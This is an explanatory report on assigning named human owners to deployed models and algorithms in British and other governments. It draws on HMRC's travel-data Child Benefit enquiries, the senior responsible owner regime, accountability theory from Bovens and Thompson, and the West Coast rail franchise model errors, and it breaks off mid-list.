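# Named Human Owners for Algorithms and AI Models in Government and Industry

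## What it means to name an owner for a model

A named owner is the person an organisation records, by name or by post, as answerable for how a deployed model or automated system behaves. A model may be a spreadsheet that forecasts passenger numbers or a machine-learning system that scores benefit claims, and it counts as deployed once people act on its output. Governments in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia now require or encourage such owners, as do banks and other companies. Their titles include senior responsible owner on a British government project and model owner in a bank. Most of the rules came after the two largest failures in the field, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In both cases, officials already held formal responsibility for what the systems did.

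Naming an owner is meant to make clear who finds out if, for example, a benefits model starts producing wrong decisions, and who can switch it off.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), faced a version of that question in 2025. It pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. The Home Office matched claimant records against airline passenger data and gave HMRC a list of those who seemed to have left. A match was weak evidence because the data included trips that passengers had booked and then cancelled. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked up each person in the payroll tax system before opening an enquiry, and dropped anyone who still had a job in Britain. That check removed 12 per cent of the matches. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office,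 Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided in May 2025 to move the check to the end of the process, because HMRC would be using temporary staff who lacked the experience to do it.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each family's payments before asking for evidence. By late July 2026, it had closed about 23,700 of the enquiries and confirmed that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

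Claimants found the fault and rang HMRC in growing numbers, MPs took up their cases, and journalists reported that the travel data included flights nobody had taken, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC's own indicators counted ineligible claims and losses prevented but did not directly measure how claimants were faring. An internal audit in December 2025 found that the scheme had no senior responsible owner and no committee responsible for approving changes to it. HMRC told the auditors that staff made each decision to suspend a payment, but the gap in ownership would have been the same if the decisions had been automated.

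### Doing, answering, liability and the power to stop

People use "responsible" for several relations to a system that can come apart. An invented example helps to separate them.

A city council uses a model to score housing benefit applications, and caseworkers check the high scorers by hand before paying. The policy owner is the head of benefits policy, who decided what the model should look for and how many honest applicants the council may delay. The technical owner runs the data team that built and maintains the model. The operational owner manages the caseworkers. One spring a supplier changes how it codes part-time earnings, and working parents begin to score too high. The technical owner could see the jump in scores if he looked, but he never meets an applicant. The operational owner hears complaints every day but has no authority to alter the model. The policy owner could ask for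 a halt, but her monthly figures show only money saved, and the finance director would have to agree.

The policy owner and her two colleagues all do tasks for the model, as does the analyst who wrote the code, but answering for the result is a separate duty. If the council records the policy owner as the named owner, she must explain the model's behaviour to councillors, including the parts that her colleagues run.

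Legal liability usually falls on the organisation rather than the named owner. An applicant who sues, for example, will sue the council. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, noted that most Western countries accept the liability of organisations in civil, administrative and even criminal law, though most European countries exempt the state itself from criminal prosecution. A court can deal with the organisation directly, without working out which official did what. A named owner may therefore have to explain a great deal about the model without being liable for damages.

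The power to stop is the formal and practical ability to suspend a system without the agreement of those who want it to continue. The policy owner in the example lacks this power because of the finance director. The engineer who looks after the council's servers has the practical ability, since he could shut the model off tonight, but not the authority. Bovens similarly distinguishes accountability from control, which he describes as "having power over". Orders, budgets and laws all direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain it. A rule that makes an official answerable for a system does not by itself give that official any power over it.

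### The problem of many hands

Ownership rules for models address an older problem, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson thought the two usual responses distorted the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical response assigns all of it to the person at the top, whatever that person did, and the collective response spreads it over everyone. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses that official.

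Those tests make more people in an organisation responsible than officials tend to admit. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects the excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because it would excuse every official in turn and leave no one responsible. Ignorance is no excuse when the official arranged not to know or neglected to find out. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. Officials who say "I had no choice" generally mean that their choices were unpleasant, and the right response is to ask what they could realistically have done instead.

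Many people had a part in the HMRC scheme. The Home Office did the matching and had advised that the data alone could not establish anyone's residence. A cross-government board approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the results. HMRC regarded the payroll check as an internal matter and did not tell the board that it was moving the check, though the board told the auditors that it would expect to hear of major changes. Staff at the workshop felt empowered to decide. Temporary staff then ran a process that others had designed. Each party can defend its own part tolerably well. By Thompson's tests, the workshop staff are the most open to blame, because the pilot had already shown that the check removed about one match in eight, and nobody carried out a formal risk assessment before moving it.

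Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them every time, but without the possibility of consequences Bovens saw only a "non-committal provision of information". Publishing facts about a system is therefore not accountability until a particular body examines them. Bovens's definition is still used in work on AI. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the explanations that language models give for their answers, starts from it and lists many hands among the barriers to accountability for AI.

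A forum facing a large organisation has to decide whom to call. Bovens described four strategies:

- Corporate: treat the organisation as a single actor and hold it to account for the collective result.
- Hierarchical: call the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private.
- Collective: hold any member answerable for everything the organisation did.
- Individual: judge each official by his or her actual contribution.

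Bovens considered the individual strategy the fairest and the collective one hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions, except in small bodies such as cabinets. The hierarchical strategy is the official route in most public organisations, as in the correspondence between HMRC's chief executive and the Treasury Committee, but it can hold someone responsible who knew nothing. The individual strategy is hard to apply in practice because somebody must first reconstruct who did what, often after the people concerned have moved on and left the organisation with what Bovens called "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

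### Naming someone in advance

Organisations name an owner to try to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, gives the fullest argument for this. He observed that investigators often find, after a failure, that the people who knew about a defect had no power to fix it, while those with the power did not know. He proposed that organisations designate particular people as overseers, with the duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If an overseer neglects that duty, "we will know whom to blame", even where many others contributed to the failure. Because the overseer is accountable for oversight, nobody has to prove that he or she caused the harm.

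Thompson attached conditions that policies can easily omit. Overseers need enough knowledge that they cannot plead ignorance, and enough independence that they cannot plead pressure. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the people who know a system best tend to be close to the colleagues who built it. He also said that adding the duty to existing job descriptions would not be enough, and that organisations would need new offices for it. In practice, organisations often add it to an existing job. When the Australian Taxation Office had to appoint an accountable official under the government's AI policy in November 2024, it chose its Chief Data Officer, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

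Naming a person can also go wrong. Thompson saw that organisations may punish individuals who could not have prevented the outcome, or let a leader "take responsibility" without consequence, which tends to cut short the search for the people responsible. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds two similar dangers in AI, where so many actors may share accountability that none answers for the outcome, or accountability may fall on an actor that cannot meaningfully bear it.

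Work on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, raises a more radical objection. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that several companies usually shape what an agent does, and that the makers of the tools it uses may fall outside the main categories of the European Union's AI Act. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves, within a formal model of people and agents working together, that responsibility for outcomes cannot always be traced to particular participants once the agents' autonomy passes a computable threshold. This is a serious problem for assigning blame after the event, but less serious for Thompson's proposal, because a duty to monitor and halt a system does not depend on tracing each outcome to its cause. The power to halt the system becomes more important, since using it may be the one thing an owner can still do reliably.

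### Why a model is harder to own than a project

Governments already knew how to put one person in charge of a project. A project has a budget, a team and an end date, and its owner can be judged on whether it delivered. A deployed model has no set end date and runs until somebody decides to turn it off, often long after the team that built it has moved on.

A model's inputs change over time. The Home Office data for HMRC's pilot covered absences over the previous 12 months, but in the full rollout it covered five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the match rate looked the same as before. One effect was a greater risk of querying claims for children born after the supposed absence. The law changes too. Some people who live in Europe can still claim Child Benefit under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union. To deal with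 those cases, HMRC replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one containing more than 70 questions, without first testing it on claimants.

Testing before release cannot catch changes of this sort. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and of specialists from more than ten American federal agencies. It reports wide agreement that organisations must keep measuring AI systems in use, but few settled methods for doing so. One of the questions it leaves open is who should do the monitoring.

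The Australian Taxation Office shows how ownership of a model can lapse after deployment. In May 2024 it had 43 of its own models in production. Auditors found that it had largely defined roles and responsibilities at the design stage for the 14 deployed since July 2023, but they found no evidence of continuing performance monitoring once those models were running. The office agreed to define accountabilities for each model and system.

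Dividing work between units makes this worse. Policy, data, software and casework commonly sit in separate units with separate managers, as they do in the invented council, and a fault that begins in one unit shows up as complaints in another. A project board brings those units together for a year or two. After launch they go back to their own work, and the owner has to find another way to hear from them.

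### Five questions for any failure

Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, complained that argument about whether accountability arrangements work was "impressionistic and event-driven" for want of a yardstick. For named owners a fairly simple one will do, provided it is the same in every case:

1. Was someone designated? A record from before the failure must identify the person or the post.
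2. Did the warning reach them?
3. Could they stop the system?
4. How long passed between the first documented warning and the halt?
5. What happened to them afterwards?

Naming an owner gives the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability someone to call to account. An owner who never received a warning can plead ignorance, and one who could not stop the system can plead compulsion, but Thompson would ask whether the owner had tried to find out and what else they could have done. Delay in stopping the system matters because harm accumulates while it runs. What happens afterwards shows whether the owner ever really risked the consequences in Bovens's definition.

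Measuring the delay requires a rule for when it starts. A written statement that this system, as designed or as running, is wrong or unlawful is enough to start the count, even if it dates from before the launch. A general caution about data is too weak, since almost every dataset comes with one.

HMRC had not designated an owner for its scheme, so there was no owner to receive a warning. Calls from claimants began to rise relative to the number of open enquiries in early October 2025, and HMRC recognised around the middle of the month that it had to act. It still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped at the end of the month, about four weeks after the calls began to rise. That is quick for such a failure, but the pace of the rollout still made those weeks expensive for families. In January 2026 a directorate responsible for customer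 service improvements took over the process. Marks accepted in his letter to the committee that HMRC had made errors. He did not identify an official accountable for moving the payroll check, and it is hard to see whom he could have named, since no owner was on record.

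## Senior responsible owners in British government projects

HMRC's auditors could treat the lack of a senior responsible owner (SRO) as a failing because British departments have had to appoint one for their projects for more than two decades. A review of government IT projects recommended the role in 2000. The SRO is the official personally accountable for delivering a project and for the benefits that justified paying for it. Officials who answer for the quality of important analytical models have the same title, but theirs is a separate job with its own rules. The records that departments publish about their algorithms also include a field with this title.

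### How the role works

Government Project Delivery, the civil service function that sets the rules for projects, defines an accountable person as someone who must justify actions or decisions to a person or body with greater authority. Only one person can be accountable for a project, and that person cannot delegate or share the duty, although two officials in a job share count as one. Responsibility, by contrast, means having some control over a piece of work, and a whole team can share it.

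The senior responsible owner (SRO) is accountable to the accounting officer, usually the department's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), who answers to Parliament for all the department's spending. The project director works full time on the project, takes the day-to-day decisions and answers to the SRO. The SRO chairs the project board and owns the business case, which sets out what the project will cost and why it is worth doing. If the reason for the project disappears, the SRO should consider stopping it.

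The rules are strictest for the Government Major Projects Portfolio, a list of the most complex and important projects. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) oversees it. An appointment to one of these projects goes through several steps:

1. The accounting officer chooses the SRO and agrees the choice with NISTA. The SRO should normally be a senior official with influence over the part of the organisation that will use the results, and cannot be a contractor.
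2. The department and NISTA agree how much time the job needs. They start from the presumption that it is full time, and they expect at least half of the SRO's time until the government approves the full business case.
3. They set a tenure, which should cover the whole project where possible and otherwise run to a particular milestone.
4. The accounting officer and NISTA issue an appointment letter that sets out the SRO's objectives, time commitment, tenure and limits of authority. The SRO can raise concerns before signing it.
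5. The department publishes the letter, with the SRO's name, within a month.

The SRO remains accountable for their decisions after the project ends, but someone else may become responsible for achieving the benefits. Government Project Delivery also warns against confusing the SRO with the service owner, who looks after a digital service for the people who use it. One person may hold both posts, but the SRO's accountability covers only delivering the project, so a model that stays in use needs another owner once the project closes.

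### Answering to Parliament

Civil servants traditionally appear before select committees, the groups of MPs that scrutinise departments, on behalf of their ministers. The guidance for these appearances is informally known as the Osmotherly Rules, after E.B.C. Osmotherly, the official who wrote the first version in 1980. Accounting officers are an exception, because they answer personally to the Public Accounts Committee for how their departments use public money. In October 2014 Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, announced a revision that made senior responsible owners of major projects another exception.

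Under the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), a committee can call an SRO to explain "the decisions and actions they have taken" to deliver the project. The accounting officer remains ultimately accountable, and the committee may call both. The SRO may also disclose that a minister or another official made a change that affected the project's cost or timing, and what the SRO advised about it. The 2014 text is still the latest version on the government's page for *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010).

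The Institute for Government, a think tank, says that committee chairs had wanted to question the officials who ran big projects, and that ministers had wanted senior responsible owners to take more public responsibility for them. Policy@Manchester (2015), a University of Manchester blog, objected that the change "narrows yet further the area of decision making for which Ministers accept responsibility".

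That objection concerns a standard clause in the appointment letters, which tells the SRO that "your accountability relates only to implementation" and leaves the minister to account for policy. The line between policy and implementation is reasonably clear for a railway, where the minister chooses the route and the SRO gets it built, but it is harder to draw for a model. The score at which a fraud model flags a claim determines how many honest claimants will be investigated, even though it looks like a technical setting. A minister could call that setting implementation while the SRO called it policy, and a committee would then have nobody to question about it.

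### The GOV.UK One Login letter

GOV.UK One Login is a programme to give people in Britain a single account for proving who they are and signing in to central government services. It replaces 190 accounts, which people reached through 44 sign-in methods. Its senior responsible owner is Natalie Jones, whose current terms date from June 2025. *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the GOV.UK One Login for Government* (Munby and Singh, 2025) is a letter to her from the permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and a director at NISTA. It confirms her appointment, which began in September 2021, and extends it to March 2028, when Munby and Singh expect all central government services to be using the system. The job takes at least 80 per cent of her time.

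Jones has considerable authority over the programme. She chairs its board, leads its development and can approve spending that follows the profile agreed with the Treasury and the department's finance director. The budget for 2025/26 was £115 million. She can also make appointments within her delegated authority, and she has a full-time programme director.

Many larger decisions need someone else's approval. The Treasury must agree to any spending that is novel or contentious, or that might create costs for other public bodies, even when the amount is within the department's limits. Two departmental committees and the Treasury must approve the business case. Changes to the programme's scope, costs, benefits or milestones go through a formal approval process, and Jones cannot change her hours or tenure unless both the department and NISTA consent. She must take any problem she cannot resolve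 first to the programme board, which she chairs. Above the board are the department's portfolio office and its executive committee.

The letter authorises her only to "recommend to the Permanent Secretary the need to either pause or terminate the programme". This is much less power than Government Project Delivery's general guide describes, which says accountability includes "yes and no authority and veto powers". There are sensible reasons for the restriction, since an abrupt halt would affect other departments' services that depend on One Login. But if the identity checks began to reject legitimate users, she would still need her permanent secretary's agreement to pause the programme, even though she is answerable to Parliament for it.

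Munby and Singh also did not name an owner for the service after March 2028. They asked for a "stable, scalable, and resilient service" by the end of this phase and noted that departments would keep running the services connected to it. The general guide recommends that appointment letters cover the SRO's relationship with the "business owner of the delivered project", but this letter does not mention one. The department may well have someone in mind, but a person wrongly locked out of a government service in April 2028 could not learn from the letter who the owner was.

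The Home Office's *Emergency Services Mobile Communications Programme SRO appointment letter for Simon Parr* makes the job full time and requires Parr to send key decisions, and anything novel or contentious, to the permanent secretary and ministers.

### Three tiers from April 2026

At first only SROs in the major projects portfolio answered personally to Parliament. On 1 April 2026 the government cut that portfolio to about 80 projects, from the 189 that NISTA (2026) counted the day before, and departments oversee the rest themselves. To be in the portfolio, a project now normally has to cost more than £1 billion over its life, support a top government priority and be among those that would benefit most from central scrutiny, according to NISTA's *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities*.

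Government Project Delivery's *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026) divides senior responsible owners (SROs) into three tiers and extends personal parliamentary accountability to the middle tier, which covers departmental major projects. These projects need Treasury approval but fall outside the central portfolio. Without this rule, the SROs of more than 100 projects could have stopped being personally accountable to Parliament. Government Project Delivery's *GPD-PN 04/26* (2026) requires departments to publish appointment letters for this tier too, if they issued them on or after 1 April 2026.

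| Type of project | Who appoints the SRO | To whom the SRO answers | Appointment letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Major Projects Portfolio | Accounting officer and the Government Head of Project Delivery, jointly | Accounting officer, ministers and Parliament | Required and public |
| Departmental major project | Accounting officer | Accounting officer, ministers and Parliament | Required, and public if issued from 1 April 2026 |
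| Any other project | The department, normally through its accounting officer | Senior managers in the department | Optional |

Whether a project needs Treasury approval depends largely on its cost, though a novel or contentious scheme may need it too. Cost is a poor guide to the harm a model can do. HMRC suspended payments to more than 20,000 families with little more than a data-sharing agreement and some temporary staff. Even if HMRC had treated the scheme as a project, it would probably have fallen into the lowest tier, where an appointment letter is optional and the SRO does not answer personally to Parliament.

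### How long SROs stay

A published name is less useful if the person has left the role by the time something goes wrong. In June 2015 the portfolio contained 149 projects with a combined lifetime cost of £511 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Delivering major projects in government* (2016). Only four of the 73 projects that had been in the portfolio since it began had kept the same SRO throughout, Civil Service World reported when the audit was published in January 2016. One National Crime Agency project had changed its SRO five times since September 2012.

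More recent figures cover only defence, which has the largest share of the portfolio. *Defence* (Pollard, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gave the average time SROs of major defence programmes had served in post. It rose from 0.5 years in 2015/16 to 1.8 in 2018/19, dropped to 1.3 the following year and stood at 2.1 in 2024/25. Programmes entering and leaving the portfolio affect the average. The figures also appear to include SROs still in post, whose full terms would be longer.

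Even with a generous allowance for this, SROs serve for much less time than their projects last. NISTA puts the average forecast length of a military project at 20.3 years and of an IT project at 10.7 years. The UK Defence Journal's *MOD project leads often without project management experience* reported an earlier count, in which defence SROs had been in post for an average of 20 months, while the median programme lasted 77 months. If Jones stays at One Login until March 2028, she will have served for more than six years, which would be unusual.

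PACAC, the parliamentary committee that examines the civil service, has accepted that long projects will inevitably lose some people and that this is sometimes desirable as a project unfolds. The Public Accounts Committee found in 2023 that continuity was improving, but that civil service pay gave senior leaders too little incentive to stay.

Turnover also weakens the claim that an SRO makes responsibility clear. When the Public Accounts Committee criticised the handling of e-Borders, a troubled border-security programme, the government rejected its conclusion about responsibility, replying in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* that e-Borders and its successors "had clear Senior Responsible Owners throughout". Even if that is true, a series of SROs can each hold the post for a time without any of them being answerable for the result. A committee would still have to work out who was in charge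 when the important decisions were made, and what that person knew.

### What SROs made of the 2014 change

*Experiencing accountability*, Michael Hayle's 2020 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, provides the best evidence on how SROs experience the role. Hayle interviewed 47 SROs in nine departments between late 2016 and early 2019, along with 16 project directors and other officials. He asked how SROs coped with the many people who demanded explanations from them, and what difference the 2014 rules had made. The Cabinet Office helped him reach participants on condition that he kept people, projects and departments anonymous. The participants were volunteers, and Hayle had himself been an accounting officer, which probably made them franker but may also have made him more sympathetic.

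Few senior responsible owners (SROs) expected to face the Public Accounts Committee. Hayle counted 42 hearings on major projects between May 2015 and October 2019, and calculated that a project had about a one in 13 chance of being called in any year. SROs attended 26 of those hearings, often beside a permanent secretary who did most of the talking. The SRO answered three of 229 questions at one hearing, but 133 of 161 at another.

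SROs still dreaded a hearing, mainly because of what colleagues would think of them. Several described it as theatre. One had a team play the part of the committee in rehearsals and planned to film the results. They worried less about the MPs' verdict on the project than about looking incompetent to their permanent secretary and to other SROs. This is the kind of informal consequence that Bovens had in mind. (Senior managers in British banks face something harsher, because regulators can fine them personally.)

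Most SROs did not think the prospect of a hearing made them work harder. It had more effect on those whose SRO role was a small part of a larger job. They took a closer interest in their projects and made sure they would hear about problems. Fear of a hearing made some SROs less open about problems. One admitted to doing everything possible "to make it appear that the project is lovely and happy" to avoid the committee.

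Such concealment matters because the system relies on SROs to rate their own projects' chances of success every quarter. NISTA publishes the SRO's last rating of the year unless it has recently supported or reviewed the project, in which case it publishes its own. The Public Accounts Committee warned in 2023 that people "may be afraid to report problems in a timely and honest way", according to Civil Service World's *Honesty needed over problematic major projects, PAC says*.

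The right to disclose a minister's interference had almost no direct effect. None of the SROs expected to use it at a hearing, and more than one called it an invitation to commit "career suicide". Some doubted that they could prove the interference, because ministers often express their wishes without putting them in writing.

Some SROs, however, found the new rules surprisingly useful within their departments. To get clear instructions or resist late changes, they reminded colleagues that SROs were personally accountable to Parliament and would have to explain any confusion there. One SRO, who could not meet all the dates in the plan, took the problem to the programme board, then to the department's executive team, and finally to the ministers' private offices. The SRO said that the guidance allowed disclosure of changes that made the programme harder to deliver, and that disclosure would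 follow unless they adjusted the programme, which they did. Hayle describes this as turning a weapon on the people who made it.

The letters did not help every SRO. Some had little chance to negotiate theirs, since the permanent secretary could find someone else. Others were well into their projects before they signed, or held letters that no longer matched what ministers wanted. SROs with little project experience were poorly placed to stand up to the Treasury, whatever their letters said. An official at the National Audit Office told Hayle that any SRO who tried to threaten a minister with exposure would be "rugby tackled by the permanent secretary" on the way in.

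Hayle relied on what SROs told him about their own behaviour and did not measure whether their projects went better. His findings still make it unlikely that the 2014 change worked mainly by frightening officials into working harder. The clearest benefit went to SROs who were confident enough to invoke the change with their superiors.

### Taking the blame for what others control

One of Hayle's SROs complained about officials at the centre of government who insisted on how to divide up contracts but would not be around if the programme collapsed. The SRO would take the blame for their decision.

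Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the person nearest the controls of a complex automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls and the automation had made those mistakes more likely.

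An SRO is in a better position than those operators. The pilots of Flight 447 had to take over from an autopilot within seconds, whereas an SRO has months to ask questions, commission reviews and object in writing. SROs are also senior enough to see a permanent secretary, and can refuse to sign a letter that promises too much, even if they may lose the job for it. Thompson's test for officials who plead compulsion applies well to SROs, because they could usually have tried something. Elish's argument is strongest where SROs lack the powers to carry out their duties. An SRO who recommends a halt and is overruled should not take the blame for the harm that follows, provided the recommendation was recorded.

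Blame is also supposed to make people think harder about their decisions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychologists' experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that telling people they would have to justify themselves could improve their judgement, worsen it or make no difference. People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to move towards that view. Those who had already committed themselves tended to look for reasons why they had been right.

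An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows that it matters when people learn that they will be held accountable. Participants read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. This bias disappeared when participants were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not when they were told afterwards.

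Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thought when people know about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached a decision than about its outcome. Most of the experiments used short laboratory tasks, with far less at stake than in a government project lasting several years, so they can only suggest how SROs will behave.

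The SRO regime meets some of these conditions. Parliament clearly has a right to ask questions, and an SRO who signs a letter at the outset knows that they may be questioned. A successor who takes over halfway has to answer for a project shaped by someone else's choices, although they also have less reason to defend those choices. Public Accounts Committee hearings fit the conditions less well. They tend to happen after a project has run into trouble, and Hayle's SROs felt that MPs wanted yes-or-no answers to complicated questions. Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee, accepted that it could be "a bit confrontational" but told Hayle that its job was to get answers for taxpayers.

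The National Audit Office's audits before those hearings are closer to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend, because its staff have time to examine how officials made their decisions. Most of the SROs in Hayle's study considered the audits effective, and many thought the hearings were much less so. But he also found that departments took the audits seriously largely because a hearing was likely to follow.

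## The West Coast rail franchise and owners for British government models

On 3 October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its award of the InterCity West Coast rail franchise after finding errors in how it had used a financial model. No official was clearly in charge of the model, and for about three months no one was clearly in charge of the competition either. The government responded by creating a second kind of senior responsible owner (SRO), who answers for the quality of a model rather than the delivery of a project.

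### The competition and the model

A rail franchise gives a private company the right to run passenger trains on certain routes for a fixed period. The West Coast franchise ran from London Euston to Glasgow, and Virgin had held it since 1997. The new contract was to last more than 13 years. Bidders competed mainly on the premiums they promised to pay the government. First Group's offer was worth £5.5 billion in present-day terms, £600 million more than Virgin's.

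A bidder can win such a contest by promising too much. It may make good profits for several years and then abandon the franchise when the payments it promised outgrow its revenue. To guard against this, the department could require the bidder's parent company to provide a "subordinated loan facility", a sum that the parent would have to lend the train operator if the operator made losses. Riskier bids needed larger facilities.

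When the department issued the tender documents on 20 January 2012, it had no method for calculating the loan. It did have a model built to test a new scheme for compensating operators when the economy did worse than forecast. The model simulated a franchise under 500 possible paths for the economy and counted how many ended with the operator defaulting. Officials decided to run each bid through it and increase the loan until the operator defaulted in no more than 4.4 per cent of the cases, or 22 out of 500. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) found that the department carried out no extra checks on the model before using it for this new purpose.

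### The errors

The model converted each bid's figures into 2010 prices and did not convert the result back, but officials read it as the cash the parent company would have to provide. Suppose an operator needed £100 million at 2010 prices to cover its losses in 2022. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year over those 12 years, it would need about £143 million, and a loan of £100 million would leave about £43 million uncovered.

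The department calculated that First Group needed a loan of £252 million. The accountancy firm PwC later worked out that the figure would have been about £355 million after inflation. The department's figure was therefore £103 million, or 29 per cent, too low. (PwC used the full model and the department a simplified table derived from it, but the difference between them was small compared with the effect of inflation.)

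The department was also inconsistent about how strongly passenger numbers respond to the economy. In the model, a 1 per cent fall in national income reduced demand by about 1.4 per cent, but officials used 1.8 per cent when they adjusted the bids for risk before putting them through the model. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young used the higher figure to test the loans that the department eventually requested. It found that operators might default in about 30 per cent of cases, or roughly 150 of the 500, against a target of 22.

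The department had told bidders in February that it would use the model to set the size of the loan. On 27 June a committee of officials used its own judgement instead, and asked First Group for £190 million and Virgin for £40 million. The department's calculations showed that Virgin needed no loan. The committee had reduced First Group's loan and increased Virgin's, which would have left the department open to a legal challenge even if the arithmetic had been right.

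None of this proves that Virgin should have won, since the department chose the winner mainly on the premiums. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) reached no conclusion on whether a sound process would have produced a different winner and found no evidence of deliberate bias against Virgin.

### Who owned the process

Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry, was chief executive of the energy company Centrica. He was also the lead non-executive member of the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the tender documents. In his report, he nonetheless severely criticised how the department had divided responsibility.

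Until late 2010, one director general ran all the department's rail work. A reorganisation then split it among three. A policy official was to be SRO for the West Coast franchise until the department issued the tender documents, when an official from the group that ran procurements would take over. The National Audit Office found that the project had no clear SRO from January to March 2012. Laidlaw dated the handover to early April and heard conflicting accounts of who had been SRO in the meantime.

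During those months, officials made several of the decisions that later caused trouble. They chose the model, issued the guidance that committed the department to using it, and decided not to show it to bidders, although they knew this increased the risk of a legal challenge. Laidlaw could not establish exactly when the department decided to use the model, or who made the decision.

At the end of March the Major Projects Authority, which then oversaw large government projects, recommended a single SRO for all the rail franchises, and the department appointed one in April. This changed little for the West Coast competition. People told the inquiry that the competition was too far advanced to reorganise. The new SRO missed some of the main meetings, and Laidlaw found little evidence that staff raised problems with the SRO or that the SRO asked about the main risks.

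Fairly junior staff from several teams did the day-to-day work, and each team tended to look only at its own part. The analysts who built the model apparently believed their job was only to supply it, not to check whether its results made sense. This is a small-scale case of the problem of many hands, because the committee used the results without understanding the calculation, and the analysts who understood it did not follow how others used the results.

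A rule about anonymity weakened oversight further. The department gave bidders code names so that senior officials could choose between them without favouritism. When Virgin complained in July, its letters revealed who the preferred bidder was, and the SRO and the permanent secretary were advised to take no further part in the decision. This removed two of the people best placed to investigate the process, although the National Audit Office thought they could still have examined how the competition had been run without helping to choose the winner.

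### The warnings

The department received several warnings about the process, though none identified the inflation error. Atkins, its technical adviser, raised concerns about the loans at least three times between December 2011 and June 2012. Virgin challenged the size of its proposed loan in a letter of 22 June. A partner at Eversheds, the department's outside law firm, learned on 29 June that the committee had used its discretion, and asked whether the published guidance allowed this. She sent the guidance to the project team's leader on 2 July and also spoke to the department's own lawyers. Laidlaw found no sign that any of them formally passed her concern to more senior officials.

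A more senior committee did ask questions on 31 July, after hearing of Virgin's complaints. It met again two working days later and endorsed the award, and only the chair and one other member attended both meetings. Its papers wrongly stated that the loan amounts had come from the 500 economic scenarios. The minister who approved the award on 14 August had received the same assurance. Laidlaw saw no evidence that ministers or the department's executive committee knew about the flaws before the award was announced the next day.

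Virgin began legal proceedings on 28 August, the day before the department was due to sign the contract with First Group. The department held off signing and commissioned PwC to analyse the loans for its defence. PwC's work revealed the inflation error, and the department cancelled the competition five weeks after Virgin sued.

By December the National Audit Office put the cost at £8.9 million:

- £1.9 million for running the competition
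- £2.7 million for preparing to defend it in court
- £4.3 million for the reviews that followed

That total excluded compensation for the bidders, which the auditors expected to be the largest item. *Taxpayer hit for £6m more in rail bid fiasco* (Sherman, 2012) put the running total at £55 million after the permanent secretary gave evidence to MPs later that month. The Public Accounts Committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013) gave a figure of at least £50 million and noted that the department had tried to save money by not using external financial advisers. The committee also complained that no single person was responsible from beginning to end, so there was "no one who had to live with the consequences".

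### An SRO for every important model

Both Laidlaw and the National Audit Office recommended a single SRO for each franchise. The National Audit Office's *Reform of the rail franchising programme* (2015) reported that the department had dealt with the problems that led to the cancellation. But other departments also relied on models and could have made similar mistakes. In October 2012 the heads of the civil service asked Nick Macpherson, the permanent secretary at the Treasury, to review how departments checked their models.

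HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) reported that government was using hundreds of models to inform policy. They included forecasts of State Pension spending and formulas for dividing money between police forces. The review asked departments to identify those that were "business critical" and recommended that each should have a single SRO throughout its life. Before anyone uses the model, its SRO has to confirm that:

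- the checks on it were appropriate and followed the rules;
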